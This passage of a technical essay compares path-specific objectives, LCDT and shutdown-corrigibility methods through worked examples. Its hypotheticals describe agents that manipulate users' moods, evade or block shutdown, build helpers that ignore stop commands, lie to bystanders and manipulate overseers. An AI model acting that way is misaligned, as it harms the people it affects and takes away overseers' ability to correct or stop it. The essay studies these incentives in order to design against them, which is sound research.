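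Either way, someone has to decide how to weigh clicks against a user's calm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. It builds on attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue various other goals. That penalty gives a rough measure of impact without a list of protected variables.

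A stricter alternative is to forbid any departure from the baseline. Carroll and colleagues found in 2024 that, in most of their examples, the only policy this rule allowed was to do nothing. In the three-post example, the rule works well as long as the tailored and inert posts both rile exactly 10% of users. If the tailored post riled 11%, the agent would have to show everyone the inert post.

A penalty also gives the agent a reason to keep people's moods near the baseline, because it adds an arrow from mood to the agent's score. How this works out depends on the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares three:

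- the starting state, which makes the agent pay for changes that it didn't cause;
- the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted;
- the state that would follow if the agent did nothing at the current step, which avoids charging it repeatedly for the same action.

Suppose 10% of users are angry at the start, and a political scandal is about to raise this to 60%. The agent can show the tailored post, which has no effect on the anger, or a soothing post that gets only 0.3 first-round clicks but keeps the share of angry users down to 20%. Without a penalty, the tailored post scores 0.6 + 0.74 = 1.34 and the soothing post scores 0.3 + 0.58 = 0.88. If the penalty is λ times the increase in the share of angry users above the starting 10%, the scores become 1.34 − 0.5λ and 0.88 − 0.1λ, so the agent chooses the soothing post once λ exceeds 1.15. If the baseline is instead what would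 happen without the agent, it already includes the scandal's effect. The tailored post then incurs no penalty, and the agent leaves people's anger alone.

Designers may want the agent to counter the radicalising activists in Carey's example, but an agent that calms the public after a real scandal is more worrying. Carey recommends an impact measure when the designers know how the variable should behave and want to prevent drift from any cause.

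Penalties can also reduce helpful behaviour. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one team, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. In cases designed to tempt the agents into a harmful favour, a penalty for harming the absent team reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. In another test, the agents received automatic feedback about errors their earlier changes had caused. This seemed to help them keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do them.

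### What a tester should measure

A tester needs to check both whether the agent gains by influencing the protected variable and how much the variable changes. An agent can do well on one check and badly on the other.

One can test for the incentive by changing whether the influence is useful and seeing if the agent behaves differently. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, includes such a comparison between two versions of a task. The agent has permission to take a certain action in both versions, but the action helps it in only one.

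For the recommender, a tester could train one copy in a simulator where riled users click more, and a second copy in a simulator where mood has no effect on clicks. In the original example, the ordinary agent would show the inflaming post in the first simulator and the tailored post in the second. The path-specific agent would show the tailored post in both. But if the inflaming post has a 70% click rate in the first round, both agents show it in both simulators. The test then fails to detect the ordinary agent's incentive, and the path-specific agent passes even though it riles 80% of users.

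Adding another post can make the two agents choose differently. Suppose a fourth post gets 68% first-round clicks and makes everyone angry. Its ordinary score is 0.68 + 0.90 = 1.58, so the ordinary agent prefers it to the inflaming post, which scores 1.52. Its path-specific score is 0.68 + 0.54 = 1.22, so the path-specific agent still chooses the inflaming post, which scores 1.24. The ordinary agent accepts fewer first-round clicks to make more people angry, which reveals its incentive to anger them.

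The tester can measure the actual change by randomly assigning people to the trained agent or the baseline policy and comparing their moods. The path-specific score can't replace this measurement, because it assumes everyone has the baseline mood. Armstrong and Gorman's example suggests also measuring unprotected variables, such as a player's skill with a mace, that carry information about the protected one. If an unprotected variable always changes together with the protected one in the training data, the tester has little reason to trust the agent's predictions of what would happen if only one changed.

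A platform could estimate a new recommender's effects before release with the method Carroll and colleagues developed in 2022, which infers users' preferences from their past clicks. In their simulation, the recommender that maximised only immediate engagement did better than the ordinary long-term one on a combined measure of actual, initial and natural preferences, but far worse than one trained on that measure. The method can therefore flag unwanted drift even when the recommender has no incentive to cause it.

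A single example can prove that a variable isn't stable. The inflaming post with 70% first-round clicks is one, because an agent that maximises only first-round clicks will show it. Proving that a variable is stable is much harder, because the tester would have to rule out harm from everything the agent might do for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a manipulable variable can't be stable under all possible behaviour, because some behaviour that harms it could also occur by accident. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and testers have to judge it from evidence about likely behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for political beliefs and for things that can be isolated, such as the code that computes a reward.

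Random sampling can also give false reassurance. Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts, and ten of them are like the inflaming post and get more first-round clicks than the rest. A tester who checks 100 posts at random has about a 90% chance of missing all ten. But the agent picks the posts with the most first-round clicks, so it will find those ten and show them to everyone. The tester would do better to check the posts that the agent ranks highest, and to check again whenever the platform adds new posts or trains a better agent.

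## Comparing what each cut removes and what it costs

Path-specific objectives and LCDT both delete arrows from a causal diagram and put assumed values in their place, but the results can be very different. Neither prevents side effects, so a designer choosing between them has to compare which incentives each removes and how much useful behaviour is lost as a result.

### The two scores in one notation

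As before, Z(ā) is the value that the protected variables would have under the default action ā. The path-specific score of an action a is

E[U(a, Z(ā))].

For LCDT, let D be all the decisions that the agent's action could influence, including its own later ones. The score is

E[U(a, D′)],

where D′ contains a separate random draw for each decision. Each draw comes from P′(d), the average over the agent's prior that LCDT puts in place of the deleted arrows.

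LCDT therefore resembles a path-specific objective that protects every later decision and takes its assumed values from a prior. If the prior assigns probability 1 to the agent taking ā, each later decision has the same probabilities under both methods. Koen Holtman noticed the similarity soon after LCDT appeared, and wrote that LCDT removes the instrumental control incentive on later decisions, as earlier designs based on causal influence diagrams had done for other variables.

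The scores can still differ, because a path-specific objective computes every value from the same chance inputs, while LCDT averages each decision separately. Suppose an assistant can book a small or a large room. The large room costs 0.3 more and is worth 1 more if both Ann and Bob come. Ann sees the booking before she decides whether to come, and Bob comes if and only if Ann does. If the assistant books the small room, Ann comes half the time.

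Under the path-specific objective with the small room as the default, Ann and Bob either both come or both stay away. The large room scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 more than the small one, so the assistant books it. LCDT deletes the arrow from the booking to Ann and the arrow from Ann to Bob, which is the last one on the path from the booking to Bob. If the prior gives the small room probability 1, Ann and Bob each come half the time, but independently, so both come only a quarter of the time. The large room then scores 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05 relative to the small one, so the assistant books the small one. If Ann couldn't see the booking, there would be no path to cut, and the assistant would book the large room under LCDT too.

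Separate averages are easier to estimate, though. In the bedtime example, no experiment could distinguish two models that gave the tailored post different path-specific scores. Suppose that everyone who stays up late, and nobody else, decides to log in the next morning, and that the platform gains only from users who do both. If the prior assigns probability 1 to the inert post, LCDT multiplies the fraction of users who stay up after the tailored post (two-thirds) by the fraction who log in after the inert post (one-third). The score is 2/9 in both models, and an experiment can measure both fractions.

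### Holtman's planning worlds

Farquhar and colleagues designed their objective as a training score, so the agent doesn't need its own causal model, whereas an agent using LCDT does because LCDT is a decision rule.

This difference comes from how people have used the two cuts, not from the cuts themselves. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* turns a designer's list of variables into a decision rule using two diagrams. The "learning world" describes the agent's real situation, where it collects data, and the "planning world" is a copy that the designer has deliberately made inaccurate. The designer finds every path in the copy that runs from a decision through a listed variable to a utility, then deletes or reroutes arrows until no such path is left. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and carries it out in the real one.

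In one example, people can send a paperclip-making agent a new reward function through an input terminal. Holtman reroutes the arrows so that all future rewards depend on the function the terminal is sending now, much like the current reward functions that Everitt and colleagues studied. The agent can still predict that typing in a more generous function would change the later signal, but that signal no longer affects its score.

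Farquhar and colleagues delete the arrows into a protected variable, whereas Holtman deletes the arrows out of it. Holtman calls an agent "indifferent" to a variable if its expected utility would be the same no matter what rule determined that variable. The paperclip agent is indifferent to the later signals. A path-specific recommender is not indifferent to mood, because angry users still click more in its model, but in that model its recommendations cannot make anyone angry.

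Rerouting protects only the signal. The agent could still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a closer supply of scrap.

### Where on the path to cut

Holtman also observed that LCDT breaks the last link in the causal path to a human decision, while a counterfactual oracle breaks the first. In his version of the oracle, the people in the planning world always see a blank screen. Suppose an oracle forecasts a share price, and both human traders and a simple trading program read its answer. In the planning world, neither sees the forecast or reacts to it, so the oracle gains nothing by moving the price. Under LCDT, the oracle ignores the human traders' reactions, but it ignores the program's only if the program has a decision label. Otherwise, it may choose a forecast that the program will help make true.

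The drawback of this earlier cut is that the oracle has no records of people looking at a blank screen. Holtman suggests that it learn instead from occasions when people received the answer to an unrelated question, which was as uninformative as a blank screen.

A designer's list can also separate two things that happen to the same person, such as a first click and a change of mood. LCDT's labels can't do this, but they cover people the designer never thought of. Holtman points out that a single variable in the model often represents a large part of the world, such as a factory's conveyor belts together with its workers, so someone may have to split it before labelling the workers' decisions. He thinks that even imperfect labels would suppress some manipulation.

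Holtman's example of a football-playing agent shows which tricks LCDT discourages. The agent shoots better to the left, and a human goalkeeper has to dive before seeing the ball move. The dive doesn't depend on the kick, so LCDT deletes nothing. If the goalkeeper expects a shot to the left, the agent may shoot right. Holtman considered this a form of deception, but another commenter replied that the shot hides nothing about what the agent wants. If there will be a second shot and the goalkeeper remembers the first, LCDT deletes the arrow from the first shot to the second dive, so the agent has no reason to waste its first shot on misleading the goalkeeper.

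### Preferences behind clicks and behind a sensor

When users' preferences affect their clicks, the path test gives the same result as for mood. A path-specific objective removes the incentive on preferences and keeps the one on clicks, while LCDT removes both.

The path-specific agent gives up changes that users might welcome. Suppose an introduction to jazz gets 0.3 clicks now and teaches people to enjoy jazz, which raises their later clicks from 0.2 to 0.8. A familiar song gets 0.5 clicks now and leaves later clicks at 0.2. An ordinary agent plays the jazz, because it scores 1.1 and the song scores 0.7. If the familiar song is the default, a path-specific agent scores the jazz at only 0.5 and plays the song. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the platform should shape people's tastes at all, a question the designer protected preferences to avoid.

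The comparison changes if a machine measures people's feelings directly. Suppose the platform replaces the second-round clicks in the three-post example with a program that estimates engagement from a wristband, awarding 0.9 for a riled user and 0.5 for a calm one. The path from post to mood to wristband to utility contains no human decision, so LCDT doesn't cut it. The LCDT agent shows the inflaming post, as it did when only the first click had a decision label. The path-specific agent still shows the tailored post, because the designer protected the mood itself, however it is measured.

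If the designer labeled the program as an agent, LCDT would delete the arrow into the program's estimate, and every post would tie again. Holtman expects LCDT to work best when a sensor or simple program provides the reward and the people nearby are only bystanders. The agent then has no reason to deceive them as it pursues the reward. The wristband meets the first condition but not the second, because its wearer is not just a bystander.

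### People who give rewards or open doors

If a person provides the reward, LCDT leaves the agent indifferent between all its actions, as in the approval test.

A path-specific objective has the same result if the designer protects the person's whole state of mind, because a reply can affect the rating only through the mind of the person reading it. The designer has to protect something narrower, which in the booking conversations that Williams and colleagues tested could be the user's belief about whether the ticket was booked. To score a false confirmation, the designer would then need to predict how someone would rate it if they had just read that their ticket was booked but believed it wasn't. Few people in real conversations are in that position, so the prediction may be little better than a guess. MONA avoids this problem by keeping the approval and cutting later rewards instead, but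 it loses strategies that the overseer can't foresee.

People can also be useful to an agent without giving the reward. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a closed door with a bystander next to it. Getting through is worth 1, and the delay from asking subtracts 0.1. The bystander opens the door 90% of the time if asked and 10% of the time if not. The robot could also take a detour worth 0.6.

| Action | Ordinary score | LCDT, uniform prior | LCDT, certain that it will ask |
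|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Wait in silence | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Take the detour | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The ordinary robot asks. With a uniform prior, the LCDT robot assumes that the door will open 37% of the time whatever it does, so it takes the detour. With a prior that makes it certain it will ask, it assumes that the door will open 90% of the time even if it doesn't ask, so it waits without asking and gets a real score of 0.1. Holtman treats the prior as a setting that designers can adjust to trade usefulness against manipulation. In this example, no prior makes the robot ask, because under LCDT asking always scores 0.1 less than waiting.

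A path-specific robot will ask as long as the designer doesn't protect the bystander's decision, but it may also lie. If shouting that there is a fire opened the door 99% of the time and carried the same penalty as asking, the robot would score 0.89 by shouting. The designer could protect what the bystander believes about fires, but would then have to anticipate the next lie. LCDT removes the gain from every lie told to the bystander, but also the gain from asking politely.

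LCDT does not stop the agent from moving the bystander out of the way. In the barging environment, the bystander's position is not a decision, so LCDT keeps the path from barging through position to the reward. LCDT does cut the agent's influence on its own next action. If the agent's prior gives more than a 10% chance that it will take the short path next, barging scores more than 1, the reward for the long path. The LCDT agent then pushes the bystander into the river, which the path-specific agent had no reason to do.

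### Shutdown instructions

Designers want an agent to respond to a shutdown instruction without trying to control it. In the terms that Carey uses, there should be a "response incentive" on the instruction, meaning that it affects the agent's choice under every optimal policy, but no instrumental control incentive. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study this with a diagram that contains the path

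first decision → human's instruction → second decision → shutdown → human's utility.

For example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking could steer the conversation so that nobody asks it to stop, or open a new chat window when somebody does.

One remedy, which Carey and Everitt trace to Taylor, is causal indifference. The agent picks the policy that maximises

E[R | do(continue)] − k · P(not shut down | do(shut down)),

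where R is its normal reward and k is a penalty for failing to shut down. Both instructions count, and the agent can't make either one more likely. Carey and Everitt describe this as a path-specific objective that blocks the path from the first decision to the instruction.

An older method, utility indifference, gives the agent compensating utility when it has to shut down, so the agent makes its first decision as if the instruction will always be to continue. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 5 by working alone, 7 with helper programs that stop on command, and 8 with helpers that ignore commands. Under utility indifference, it builds the helpers that ignore commands. Under causal indifference with k = 20, the options score 5, 7 and 8 − 20 = −12, so it builds the helpers that stop.

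Holtman's stop button has a similar weakness. Pressing the button does nothing in the agent's planning world, so the agent doesn't mind a press but has no reason to build stop buttons into other agents. He also describes a remaining incentive to block the button. The agent might threaten people into producing paperclips, and the threats would work better if nobody could reach the button.

Carey and Everitt prove that, under certain conditions and with a large enough k, a causally indifferent agent is "shutdown instructable". This means that:

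- the agent is obedient, so it always shuts down when told to;
- the human is vigilant, so they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, it would be better than letting the agent continue;
- the agent is cautious, so shutting it down would not leave the human worse off than a neutral level of zero.

Obedience, caution and human vigilance together guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least zero, but the proof derives only obedience. A policy that disobeys with probability p loses kp, which outweighs any gain once k is large enough. The theorem assumes that obedience is possible and that the highest-scoring policies will be cautious and keep the human vigilant.

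The second assumption is doubtful, because a causally indifferent agent has no reason to keep the human informed. A warning could affect the agent's score only by changing the instruction, and the objective cuts that path. The agent does have a reason to keep its receiver working, since it is penalized if an instruction to shut down doesn't get through. So it will listen carefully to instructions from a human who may not know what it is doing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that an agent must not cause shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage them. Causal indifference also removes the incentive to do that.

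The agent may also manipulate the human as a side effect. Carey and Everitt give an example in which manipulation earns a small reward by another path and sometimes stops the human from asking for a shutdown they want. The causally indifferent agent manipulates the human and then obeys whatever they say, which gives the human an average utility of −1/4. Carey and Everitt propose making obedience, vigilance and caution constraints the agent must satisfy. However, the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility, and a designer who knew that utility could have the agent maximise it.

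LCDT also removes any gain from influencing the human's request. But it deletes the arrow from the request to the agent's own later decision too, because that arrow is the last one on a path to that decision. While the agent prepares, it therefore assumes its later self will be equally likely to shut down with or without a request. If its helper programs count as decision-makers, it also sees no difference between helpers that obey and helpers that don't.

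A newer proposal, *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), aims to avoid the loss in performance. It lets the agent refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, without penalty. It then rewards each action with the value the agent predicts for that action if it refuses updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. In Hudson's example, an agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and can detour to press a button that disables such requests. The table uses invented values, with a bonus of 0.1.

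| Action | Original value | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes straight to its target and accepts a shutdown if one comes. Hudson proves that the transformed goal performs as well as the original until the first request, provided that actions have the same effects whichever goal the agent has. Other ways of preventing an update must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, or it may use them. Hudson relies on the original goal to motivate the agent to keep the human informed and make shutdown harmless, so the transformation doesn't solve the problems that causal indifference left open.

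These methods suit a single instruction better than a continuing conversation. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* considers an AI that learns from examples in which people's wishes never depend on what it does. This may be good enough for a stop button, because the request is a single bit of information and the AI shuts down before it learns much about how people react to it.

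The post contrasts this with an AI that orders food for a meetup. In training, people ask for a randomly chosen food, and the AI is rewarded for serving it. Outside training, people also object to what the AI has just suggested. After several such objections, the AI may infer that people are reacting to its suggestions, conclude that their remarks are uninformative about which food will be rewarded, and stop listening. Training would rarely correct this mistake. If an objection followed a suggestion by chance one time in ten during training, five in a row would occur only once in 100,000 attempts.

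### The price in the three-post example

The next table gives the real results for the original three posts, with both clicks labelled as decisions for LCDT. The LCDT agent's scores are tied, so we assume it chooses at random.

| Agent | Chosen post | True expected clicks | Chance that the user ends up riled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Inflaming | 1.32 | 0.80 |
| Path-specific | Tailored | 1.14 | 0.10 |
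| LCDT | Any of the three | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The path-specific objective reduces clicks per user by 0.18, or 14%, and LCDT reduces them by 0.32, or 24%. For each user kept from getting riled, the platform loses about 0.26 clicks with the path-specific objective and about 0.69 with LCDT. If the LCDT agent broke ties in favour of the inert post, it would rile only 10% of users but get 0.54 clicks per user.

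The loss in reward from using a path-specific objective depends on how much of the reward came through the protected variable. This loss was large in the barging environment and negligible in the recommender simulation.

### Questions for choosing a cut

A designer could work through these questions in order:

1. Does a path run from the agent's decision through the variable to a utility? If not, there is nothing to cut.
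2. Does the agent have to influence people's decisions to do its job? If it does, as a recommender or the delivery robot does, LCDT will remove most of its usefulness. An agent that only imitates or predicts people may lose little.
3. Can the agent profit from the harm without going through anyone's decision? The wristband and the river are examples. LCDT leaves such paths open, so the designer has to protect the variable by name.
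4. Can the designer predict what would happen if the protected variable kept its assumed value while everything else changed? If the data contain no such cases, the score depends on a guess.
5. Would the action with the best new score still harm the variable? If so, the designer needs a penalty as well, or has to take that action away from the agent.
6. Does anyone rely on the agent to look after the variable, for example by keeping an overseer informed? The designer then has to require this separately, and a reward for it would give the agent a reason to influence the overseer again.
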